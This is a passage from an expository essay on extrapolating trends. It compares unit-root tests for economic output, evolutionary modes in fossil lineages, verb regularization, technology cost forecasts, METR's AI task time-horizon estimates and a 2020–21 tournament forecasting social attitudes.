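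For very long forecasts, the two accounts may also differ less than they seem to. Suppose a stable trend shifts by 30 per cent about once a century, and the shift is as likely to be up as down. Its expected variance per year is 0.01 × 30² = 9, the same as for a random walk with annual steps of 3 per cent, so a forecast a century ahead has the same variance under either account. Over five years the risks are quite different, because the trend has a 95 per cent chance of not shifting at all. A forecaster who accepts Perron's account still needs to estimate how often breaks occur, which is hard to do from a record with only one or two of them.

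### The variance ratio

John Cochrane approached the problem in 1988 by asking how much of the variation in output is permanent. His method compares changes over short and long intervals. In a random walk, the variance of a change over k years is k times the variance of a one-year change. In a series with a stable trend, a change over k years is

y(t+k) − y(t) = b·k + u(t+k) − u(t)

The first term is fixed, and the variance of the other two stops growing once the interval is long enough for old deviations to fade. The variance ratio is the variance of k-year changes divided by k times the variance of one-year changes. As k grows, it stays at one for a random walk and falls towards zero for a stable trend.

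The table below gives the variance of changes for four imaginary series, each with a one-year variance of 1. In the mixed series, permanent steps contribute 0.4 of this variance and deviations that last one year contribute the other 0.6.

| Series | 1 year | 5 years | 25 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 1 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| Stable trend, deviations last one year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
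| Stable trend, 90% of a deviation carries over each year | 1 | 4.1 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Permanent steps and one-year deviations | 1 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 40.6 |

The ratio for the mixed series is 10.6/25, or 0.42, at 25 years, and as the interval lengthens it approaches 0.4, the permanent share of the one-year variance. The ratio is more informative than a yes-or-no test, but estimating it takes a lot of data. At five years, the stable trend with slow recovery is hard to tell from a random walk. At 25 years, its ratio is 0.37, close to that of the mixed series. The two differ clearly only over much longer intervals, and a century of data contains just four non-overlapping periods of even 25 years.

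Stock and Watson report that Cochrane found evidence of a smaller permanent component than the usual simple models implied. They also cite John Campbell and Greg Mankiw's warning that variance ratios over long intervals can be substantially biased when the data cover only 30 to 40 years.

Stock and Watson used six models of postwar US output to estimate how much the long-run forecast of output should rise after an unexpected increase of 1 per cent in one quarter. The forecast would not change for a stable trend and would rise by 1 per cent for a random walk. The estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, although all six models fitted the data well and produced similar short-run forecasts. An estimate above 1 per cent means that output is forecast to rise further after the initial increase.

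### Whether the data can decide

In 1990 Lawrence Christiano and Martin Eichenbaum questioned whether economists could ever know if output had a unit root. Cushman notes their point that a series without a unit root can look very much like one that has it. If ρ is 0.99, for example, 55 per cent of a disturbance remains after 60 years, and economists could not reliably distinguish this from a permanent effect with only 60 years of data. A series with a unit root can also have permanent steps so small that temporary deviations obscure them for a century.

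More tests have not removed the difficulty. Cushman collected 33 published test results for postwar US output and found that 12 of them rejected a unit root. But economists had applied many tests to nearly the same data, so some rejections were likely even if output had a unit root. He ran 42 tests on data from 1947 to 2007 and used simulated series with a unit root to judge how unusual the whole set of results was. Taken together, the tests did not reject a unit root at the 5 per cent level. Cushman considers this a weak result because the tests may still lack the power to detect a stable trend.

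Forecasters may do better not to choose between a stable trend and a wandering level. Cushman compared six models' forecasts of the recoveries from seven postwar recessions, up to five years ahead. Two of the models, including one that Cochrane had proposed in 1994, allow for both permanent and temporary disturbances. Cochrane's model uses household spending on services and non-durable goods to tell them apart. Households that expect a loss of income to be temporary tend to keep spending, so a fall in output without a fall in consumption suggests a rebound. If consumption falls too, the loss is more likely to last.

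| Disturbances in the model | Data | Average error, seven recessions | Average error without 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent and temporary | Output and consumption | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Permanent and temporary | Output | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| All with permanent effects | Output | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| All with permanent effects | Output and consumption | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| All temporary | Output | 2.8% | 2.0% |
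| All temporary | Output and consumption | 4.4% | 2.6% |

Cochrane's model had the lowest average error with or without the 2007–09 recession. The ranking of the other models changes when that recession is left out. The stable-trend model of output alone then did better than both models in which all disturbances have permanent effects. The choice of model mattered less outside recessions. When Cushman made forecasts from every quarter in the decades before the 2007–09 recession, the typical error five years ahead was between 5.0 and 5.4 per cent for all six models.

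Seven recessions are a small sample, and Cushman used revised data that forecasters would not have had at the time. Cochrane's method also depends on a second series that responds to lasting changes but responds little to temporary ones. Economic theory gave a reason to use consumption as that second series, but a forecaster with only one series has to infer from its past movements alone how much of the latest change will last.

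## Fossil lineages and word forms: how often is change directional?

The United States has only one history of national output, which makes it hard to tell what kind of process produced it. Palaeontologists have measured hundreds of fossil lineages, so they can ask how often each kind of process occurs. A typical record gives the average size or shape of a shell, tooth or skeleton in successive layers of rock. The trait may follow a random walk with drift, which is directional change, or a random walk without drift. It may also show stasis, fluctuating around a fixed value like a series with a stable trend of zero slope.

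### Why a random walk has no rate of evolution

Palaeontologists can measure the speed of evolution by dividing the net change in a trait by the time it took. Bookstein (1987), in *Random walk and the existence of evolutionary rates*, argued that they must first reject a random walk without drift, because such a walk has no rate. Its typical net change grows only with the square root of time, so its apparent rate falls over longer intervals. If a lineage follows such a walk with a typical step of 1 unit per thousand years, its apparent rate is typically 1 unit per thousand years over a single step, 0.1 over a hundred thousand years and 0.01 over ten million.

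Bookstein therefore divided net change by the square root of elapsed time. For a random walk, the result has about the same typical size over any interval, but it grows with the interval if change is directional and shrinks if the lineage is in stasis. He warned that a random walk is hard to reject, since random walks reproduce the jumps, trends and irregular cycles that look so convincing in the fossil record.

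As with unit-root tests, though, a test on a short record may fail to reject a random walk because the record contains too little information. Gene Hunt, a palaeontologist at the Smithsonian Institution, proposed comparing the three possibilities without treating any of them as the default.

### Hunt's survey of 251 fossil sequences

*The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis* (Hunt, 2007) applied this approach to 251 series from 53 lineages. The series included 70 from molluscs, 60 from ostracods (tiny crustaceans), 60 from single-celled foraminifera and 40 from mammals. Each had 6 to 114 samples.

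For each model, Hunt found the parameter values that gave the observed data the highest probability, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood, L. A random walk has one parameter, the variance of its steps. Directional change adds the average step, while stasis has a fixed value and a variance around it. A model with more parameters can usually fit better even if the extra ones describe only noise, so Hunt used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises each parameter:

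AIC = 2K − 2·ln L

Here K is the number of parameters, and the model with the lowest score is preferred. Hunt used a corrected version, AICc, which penalizes parameters more heavily when the series is short. The scores also determine each model's Akaike weight, its share of the total support. The weight is proportional to exp(−D/2), where D is the difference between the model's score and the lowest score.

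Hunt's lecture slides, *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, include as one example data on the number of rings on the body of the trilobite *Flexicalymene* over about two million years. The researchers who collected the data saw a pulse of change, but a later author cited the same data as an example of gradual change. Hunt added a fourth model, in which a sudden jump separates two periods of stasis.

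| Model | Parameters | AICc | Akaike weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stasis with one jump | 4 | 7.42 | 0.505 |
| Random walk | 1 | 8.01 | 0.375 |
| Directional change | 2 | 10.31 | 0.119 |
| Unbroken stasis | 2 | 49.48 | 0.000 |

The data rule out unbroken stasis but hardly distinguish the jump from an ordinary random walk.

Across the whole survey, directional change was the best of the three original models in only 13 series, or 5 per cent. A random walk was best in 49 per cent and stasis in 46 per cent. Stasis was less common in traits related to body size (37 per cent) than in shape traits (nearly 60 per cent).

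Even some of the 13 may be false positives. In a long series, adding drift to a random walk lowers −2·ln L by roughly the square of the estimated drift measured in standard errors, while the extra parameter adds a penalty of 2 points. The directional model therefore scores better if the estimated drift is more than √2 (about 1.4) standard errors from zero. A walk without drift passes that threshold by chance about 16 per cent of the time, though the correction in AICc reduces this to a few per cent for the shortest series. Hunt classed about 10 per cent of the series that were not stasis as directional, so chance could explain many of them. Hunt's earlier conference abstract, *Evolutionary Mode in Fossil Sequences*, also describes its figure for directional change (under 10 per cent) as almost certainly too high because of investigator bias. Palaeontologists may, for instance, prefer to study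 lineages that seem to be changing.

### What the survey could have missed

Short records can also hide real trends. In *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, Hohmann, Koelewijn and colleagues (2024) simulated lineages whose drift over two million years was about seven times the typical random movement. With only five samples per lineage, the tests classed every lineage as a random walk. With ten or more, the tests nearly always strongly supported directional change.

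Where layers of rock were missing, a long gap made steady change look like a sudden jump, while a lineage in stasis looked the same on both sides. Many short gaps distorted the pattern much less than a few long ones. The gaps barely affected the choice among the three models, but a drift that strong is easy to detect, and the simulations don't show how well a weaker one could be detected despite such gaps. Hohmann and colleagues also cite simulations by Bjarte Hannisdal in which any kind of evolution looked like stasis when samples were small.

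Hunt's models allow for sampling error, which on average made up 44 per cent of the variance in his series. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, objects that the step variance is extremely difficult to estimate when measurement errors are realistic. The estimate is often negative, and the researcher then has to set it to zero, which turns the directional walk into a straight line plus sampling error. Forecasts from such a line would greatly understate the uncertainty.

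Natural selection can also move a trait without producing a lasting trend. Michael Bell and colleagues studied about 5,000 fossil stickleback fish from an ancient lake whose yearly layers allowed them to follow the population at intervals of 250 years. The fish were losing their bony armour, and there was independent evidence that selection was responsible, but numerous tests for directional change failed to find it. Hunt and colleagues then fitted a model in which selection pulls a trait towards a new optimum:

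y(t) = y(t−1) + a·(optimum − y(t−1)) + e(t)

Here a is the fraction of the remaining gap that closes at each step. This model fit better than the random walk, with an Akaike weight above 0.99. Suppose a trait starts at 0, the optimum is 10 and a is 0.2. Without the random steps, the trait reaches 6.7 after 5 steps and 9.9 after 20. A straight line through the first five steps would predict 27 at step 20. Most fossil records are sampled more coarsely, so the whole change would look like a single jump in them.

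*Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015) added to the original three models others that let a lineage jump or switch from one kind of change to another. The new models often fitted better, especially for series with many samples. Directional change rose to 13 per cent, partly because the new method was better at detecting noisy trends, but it was still uncommon. A long record may therefore give false confidence, since it is also more likely to contain a structural break.

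Such a break can occur when some lineages die out and others survive. In *A Shift In The Long-Term Mode Of Foraminiferan Size Evolution*, Payne, Jost and colleagues (2013) found that the size of fusulinids, an order of foraminifera, followed atmospheric oxygen levels until the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago, wiped them out. Afterwards, stasis or a random walk best described size change in the main surviving orders, so a forecast based on the earlier link with oxygen would have failed.

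### When an average rises without any push

The average of many lineages can rise even if none of them tends to increase. In 1996 Stephen Jay Gould illustrated this with a drunkard who staggers at random between the wall of a bar and the gutter. Because the wall blocks one side, the drunkard eventually falls into the gutter, although no step is more likely to go that way. Gould thought that life had become more complex for a similar reason, since it began near the minimum possible complexity and could spread in only one direction.

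In 1994, Daniel McShea named two kinds of trend, driven and passive. In a driven trend, forces push most lineages the same way, while a passive trend is the net result of changes in different directions, often near a boundary (Gregory 2008, *Evolutionary Trends*).

Suppose many lineages all start at size 1, the smallest possible. In the passive case, each grows or shrinks by 1 at every step with equal probability, except that a lineage of size 1 stays at 1 instead of shrinking. In the driven case, the probability of growth is 60 per cent.

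| | Average after 100 steps | Average after 400 steps | Still at size 1 after 400 steps | Chance that a large lineage grows next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.5 | 16.5 | 4% | 50% |
| Driven | 23 | 83 | almost none | 60% |

The passive average rises by 7.5 in the first 100 steps and by only 8 in the next 300, because fewer lineages remain near the boundary. Extrapolating the first 100 steps in a straight line would give 31 after 400 steps, nearly twice the true figure. A lineage far from the boundary has no upward tendency. McShea gave the example of intelligence in primates. If it rose through a passive trend, our species would be as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

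The simplest way to tell a driven trend from a passive one is to check whether the minimum size rises along with the average, which usually happens only in a driven trend. But the minimum can also rise because the smallest lineages happened to die out, so Gregory considers comparisons of ancestors with their descendants more powerful. The trend is driven if most descendants of an ancestor well away from the boundary are larger than it was, and passive if increases and decreases are about equally common. Palaeontologists can rarely identify true ancestors, though, so they often have to compare earlier and later species of the same group instead.

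Comparing only the earliest and latest members of a lineage can be misleading. Horses changed little in size for the first 35 million years of their 55-million-year history. They then diversified, and some groups grew while others stayed the same size or shrank. For a long time this history looked like steady growth, because the earliest horses were small and the surviving ones are large. If the dwarf genus *Nannippus* had been the only survivor, the same history would hardly have suggested a trend towards large size.

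Some trends do appear to be driven. Stanford News (2015) reports that Noel Heim and colleagues could not reproduce the rise in the average and maximum size of marine animals with simulations of undirected change. A trend may also be partly driven and partly passive, and *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang, 2001) gives a method for measuring the two parts. Any test of whether moral history has a direction must also distinguish driven from passive change.

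### English verbs and the grouping of years

Linguists have borrowed biology's distinction between directed and undirected change. When two forms of a word compete, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", one may spread because speakers prefer it. But its share can also wander if speakers copy at random from the forms they hear. *Evolutionary forces in language change* (Ahern, Newberry and colleagues, 2016) tested for a preference in American texts from 1810 to 2009, using 704,081 occurrences of 36 verbs that have both a regular and an irregular past tense. The final version was published in *Nature* in 2017, with Mitchell Newberry as first author.

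They used the Frequency Increment Test, which geneticists had developed to detect natural selection. If v₁ and v₂ are a form's shares at times t₁ and t₂, the test rescales the change between them:

Y = (v₂ − v₁) / √(2·v₁·(1 − v₁)·(t₂ − t₁))

The rescaling is necessary because random copying changes a form's share most when the two forms are about equally common. Over ten years, a rise from 50 to 55 per cent gives a Y of 0.022, while a rise from 5 to 10 per cent gives 0.051, so it is stronger evidence of a preference. If change is undirected, the values of Y should average about zero, and a t-test checks whether the observed average is too far from zero to be chance.

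The test rejected undirected change at the 5 per cent level for six verbs. Four were moving towards the irregular form ("dove", "woke", "lit" and "snuck") and two towards the regular one ("weaved" and "smelled"), although linguists generally expected verbs to become more regular. With 36 tests, about two false positives are likely even if speakers have no preference, which is why the researchers put the false discovery rate at 30 per cent. They concluded that chance plays a larger part in language change than linguists had assumed. Among verbs with no sign of a preference, they found that the shares of the two forms fluctuated more for rarer verbs.

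The other 30 verbs may still have had a direction that the test missed. The researchers replied to this concern that "burn" occurs 6,097 times, more often than several verbs that showed signs of selection. But they grouped each verb's occurrences into a few periods, and "burn" had only nine, which leaves eight changes to test. The average of those changes has to be at least about 0.84 times their standard deviation to be significant, however many times the verb occurs.

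Criticism focused mainly on the grouping. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018; final version 2020) repeated the analysis with 13 different groupings. Most flagged three to seven verbs, which supports the original conclusion that clear cases of selection are a minority. But the flagged verbs varied with the grouping. "Sneak" was significant in almost all groupings with periods of variable length and in none with periods of fixed length. Only 9 to 11 verbs showed no sign of selection under any variable-length grouping.

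"Burn" shows how this happens. When the data are grouped by decade, the regular form "burned" rises from 36 to 62 to 82 per cent in the first three decades, which looks like strong selection. The original analysis used a much longer first period, in which "burned" already made up 86 per cent of the total, so most of the rise disappeared from the data. The test also assumes that the rescaled changes follow a normal distribution. That assumption often fails for the S-shaped curve typical of language change, in which a new form spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Only 63 per cent of the results from the 13 groupings met the assumption.

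Karjus and colleagues think the method may be good enough to estimate how common selection is across many words, but is unreliable for deciding what happened to a particular word. Even across many words, the share of changes classed as directional depends on which changes researchers choose to study. *Detecting directional forces in the evolution of grammar* (2021) examined the replacement of "be" by "have" in phrases such as "she is arrived", and classed the change as directional for 17 of 19 verbs, though its data were too sparse for the test to be reliable. Linguists already knew that "have" had largely replaced "be", so a high share is unsurprising.

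## Technology costs and AI capabilities: extrapolating a random walk that has drift

Directional change was uncommon among the fossil lineages, but it is common in the costs of manufactured technologies. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. The price of coal rose and fell by a factor of about three over 150 years and ended close to its 1890 level, much as a random walk without drift might. These patterns might not continue, and coal could become cheap and solar power expensive again. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, addressed this objection by testing how well forecasts that extend past patterns would have worked for 53 technologies.

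### How large the drift is

Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. A constant percentage fall in cost is a constant step in its logarithm, so a drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 9.5 per cent a year. The model is a noisy version of Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Earlier researchers had usually fitted a stable trend instead. Most of the cost series are too short for a unit-root test, so Farmer and Lafond compared the two models' forecasts. The random walk was more accurate on average, especially a few years ahead.

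They began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and household appliances. The table gives their estimates for five of these. The last two columns apply the first section's formulas for estimating drift and ignore any correlation between steps.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in log cost | Standard deviation of changes | Drift in standard errors | Record needed for two standard errors |
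|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 12.7 | about 1 year |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | 3.5 | about 4 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 3.8 | about 9 years |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | 0.22 | 2.6 | about 11 years |
| Primary aluminium | 40 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 1.6 | about 64 years |

For the dollar–euro rate, the last column would be 120 years. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve quickly also have larger steps, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Given that relationship, extrapolating from only five yearly changes should beat the no-change forecast for any technology whose cost falls by more than one or two per cent a year.

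Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, maize and nuclear electricity. This choice favours extrapolation because they based it on the full records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled was less likely to stay in the sample. However, they report that their main results did not depend on which series they included.

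### Forecasting the past from earlier data

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting a technology's costs from a past year, using only the six most recent annual costs at that point. They took the average of the five yearly changes as the drift, extended it up to 20 years ahead, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts. They chose such a short window because it allowed many tests, although the forecasts could have been more accurate with longer records.

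Forecasts usually miss by more for transistors than for aluminium, because transistor costs move in larger steps. To pool the results, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the standard deviation of the five changes used to make the forecast. The error formula derived in the first section gives the expected squared error as h + h²/5, where h is the number of years ahead. They doubled this, because five changes also give a poor estimate of the step size. Ten years ahead, the expected squared error is 2 × (10 + 20) = 60, so the typical error is nearly eight times the standard deviation of those five changes.

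The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond put this down to correlation between successive steps. A year in which a cost falls unusually fast tends to precede another fast year, so deviations build up more than they would in a pure random walk. Their revised model is

y(t) − y(t−1) = m + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

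where m is the drift, v(t) is an independent shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that also affects this year's change.

A θ of 0.63, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next, matched the observed errors. Estimates from the individual cost series gave a weighted average θ of only 0.25, or a correlation of 0.24. Averaging may partly explain the lower figure. Many of the yearly costs are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk this way produces a correlation of about 0.25 even when its steps are independent. Averaging can't account for the higher figure, and the series are too short to show why the two estimates differ.

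Because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the forecast errors, the match in overall size is not independent evidence for the model. Better evidence is that this one value worked at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years, and that the errors also had the predicted distribution. The model did less well one and two years ahead, where errors were visibly larger than predicted, though within the range of chance. There was also some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast more than 11 years ahead, although few series are long enough to test this.

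The best evidence that the drifts were stable is that errors shrank as the window grew from 4 to 16 changes, by about as much as they should if the drift were constant. If a technology's drift changed often, old data would mislead the forecaster and a short window would do better. Several of the series did have structural breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make extrapolation useless.

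### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond used all 33 yearly changes up to 2013 to forecast the price of solar modules. The drift was −0.10, the standard deviation of the changes was 0.15, and they kept θ at 0.63. For 2030, which is 17 years ahead, the point forecast is

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = 0.15

or 15 cents per watt in 2013 dollars. With correlated steps, the variance of the error in the logarithm of the price is

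s²·[(1 + 2θ(T−1)/T + θ²)·(h + h²/T) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

where s is the standard deviation of the changes and T is their number. Setting s = 0.15, T = 33 and h = 17 gives a variance of 1.07 and a standard error of 1.03. Since the error is in logarithms, one standard error means multiplying or dividing the price by 2.8. The same calculation for other years gives the following forecasts.

| Year | Point forecast per watt | 95 per cent interval | Chance of a price above that of 2013 |
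|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 | 14% |
| 2025 | $0.25 | $0.05 to $1.23 | 7% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5% |

The forecast becomes less precise further ahead, but the price is less likely to have risen, because the expected decline grows faster than the standard error over this period. An investor could therefore be more confident of a price drop by 2030 than of one by 2014, but much less sure of the actual price. Without correlation between steps (θ = 0), the chance of a higher price in 2030 would be about 1 per cent instead of 5.

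Because the intervals are so wide, the later price of solar modules is also a weak test of the method. Any price in 2025 between 5 cents and $1.23 would be consistent with the forecast. The thousands of forecasts for other technologies are a better test of whether the intervals have the right width.

Expert judgement is the usual alternative, and its record is mixed. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. In one survey, individual experts' ranges for the future cost of solar electricity were much narrower than the random walk's ranges for modules. In another, experts' estimates of the chance that modules would cost less than $0.30 a watt in 2030 were broadly in line with the model's estimate of about 75 per cent. Farmer and Lafond recommend using both methods, since experts may know of a coming change that the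 cost record does not yet show.

Forecasters can also base a projection on production instead of time. Wright's law holds that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that such forecasts were only slightly more accurate than extrapolation over time, and that when one method made a large error the other usually did too. The two methods give similar forecasts because production often grows at a steady rate. If it doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, both methods forecast a 20 per cent fall in cost every two years. The forecasts would differ if production stopped growing, and a record of steady growth can't show which would be right.

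### A drift that moved: the length of tasks AI can complete

AI capabilities have also improved roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate has changed greatly within two years. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the 50 per cent time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to AI agents. For each AI model, they fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent may finish them much faster.

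Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024. They predicted that if the trend continued and applied to real work, AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. METR (2026) revised its tasks and published new estimates in January. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

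These rates imply very different futures, because the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year when it doubles every d months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 48 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 300 times |
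| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 100 times |

A working month is about 167 hours. From a one-hour horizon, AI would reach month-long tasks in a little over four years at the March 2025 rate, and in just over two years at the November 2026 rate.

The original trend, a doubling every seven months, soon proved too slow. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's revised tasks. The trend implied that the best models would reach 146 minutes nine months later. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, scored 320 minutes (95 per cent interval 170 to 729). On the original tasks, the forecast would have been 137 minutes, which was within the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on those tasks. The trend implied a horizon of about 8 hours by November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues report up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

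Even so, extrapolation was far more accurate than forecasting no change. After 21 months, the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of about 3.4, while a no-change forecast would have been too low by a factor of 27. An outdated estimate of drift can still be worth using when the drift is this strong. But a short window of recent models would have given a better forecast than the whole record since 2019, the opposite of what Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs.

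### Break, acceleration or different tasks

The faster rate may come from a single structural break, perhaps in 2024. METR's January estimates seem to support this, since the doubling time is shorter for later starting years. But choosing a starting year also sets the starting level. On the revised tasks, the first version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. OpenAI's next leading general model, GPT-4o, reached only 5 or 6 minutes 14 months later, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes 18 months after that. The horizon doubled about every five months if measured from GPT-4, but about every three if measured from GPT-4o. A trend that begins in 2024 leaves out the slow year and keeps all of the later growth, and a walk with constant drift also has slow and fast periods.

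With steady acceleration, by contrast, the doubling time would keep shrinking. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic one, which speeds up until it reaches infinity at a finite date, but that comparison covers only models released up to March 2025. The newer estimates do not clearly favour acceleration either. November's figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January for models since 2024. Steady acceleration should have produced a lower figure, though this is weak evidence because the tasks and models differ.

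One plausible cause of acceleration is that AI companies use AI to develop better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at one company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like a bigger change. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

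The choice of models also affects the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI) that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the rate afterwards. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend. After a single jump that triples the horizon, a forecast at the old rate stays too low by a factor of three. If the doubling time has instead fallen from 7 months to 3.6, the same forecast falls behind by another factor of three every year.

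Part of the change comes from METR changing the tasks. In January, it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. When it re-estimated mostly the same models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although those models had not become any more capable. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update again added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

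Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that AI models move from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon's growth could therefore speed up or slow down as models pass through different parts of the scale, even if their underlying ability improved steadily.

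Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. If every task took people half as long as METR assumed, every model's horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain timings, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The trend would change if the errors depended on task length. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

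Estimates for individual models are much less certain. METR's January set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so some of the apparent speed-up could be a statistical artefact. The ends of that range are 3.7 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at the November rate.

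Data from real work also show rapid improvement, but from a lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. If success declines with task length along the kind of curve METR uses, the 50 per cent horizon rose from a little under an hour to a little over two, doubling about every five months. This estimate is rough because it uses only two success rates at each date, and researchers may have changed the kinds of task they gave to agents.

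The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. METR cautions that its tasks are better specified than most work and easier to score automatically. A forecaster can therefore estimate the benchmark's drift well and still be wrong about when AI will be able to do a particular job.

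## A forecasting tournament on social attitudes, 2020 to 2021

Costs and benchmark scores can have a strong drift, but this is little evidence about whether changes in attitudes persist. One direct test is to ask people to forecast attitudes, then compare the forecasts with what happens. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports such a test from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Collaborative recruited teams of researchers, mostly social scientists, to forecast 12 monthly series for the United States, and compared their accuracy with that of simple statistical methods.

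### The series and the two rounds

Six of the series measured bias, using data from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of their attitudes. Explicit bias is what people report when asked, for example, how warmly they feel towards Black and white Americans. Researchers infer implicit bias from reaction times, such as how much faster someone sorts words when "male" shares a key with "career" than when it shares one with "family". There was one explicit and one implicit measure each for bias against African Americans, bias against Asian Americans, and the stereotype that links men with careers and women with family.

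Three series estimated life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion from the language of Twitter posts. Two came from polls on which party people would support in a congressional election. The last, political polarization, was the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president in Gallup polls.

In the first round, teams received 39 months of data, from January 2017 to March 2020, and forecast every month from May 2020 to April 2021. They could choose which series to forecast and how, and 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. In the second round, 120 teams received data up to September 2020 and submitted 546 forecasts for November 2020 to April 2021. For comparison, the Collaborative also collected first-round forecasts from 802 members of the public, who saw the same data.

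### Scoring forecasts on different scales

An error of two points means something different for a poll than for a reaction-time test. The Collaborative therefore used the mean absolute scaled error, which Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed for comparing forecasts of different series:

score = average size of the forecast errors / average size of the past one-month changes

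The denominator is what the average error of no-change forecasts would have been one month ahead on the historical data. A score of 1 means the new forecasts missed by that amount on average, and a score of 2 means they missed by twice as much.

The accepted manuscript of the same paper, *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* by Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, lists the winning teams' errors in their original units. The first-round winner for polarization missed by an average of 2.04 percentage points and scored 0.99, so the gap had typically changed by about 2.06 points from one month to the next. A team that missed by 4.1 points would have scored 2.

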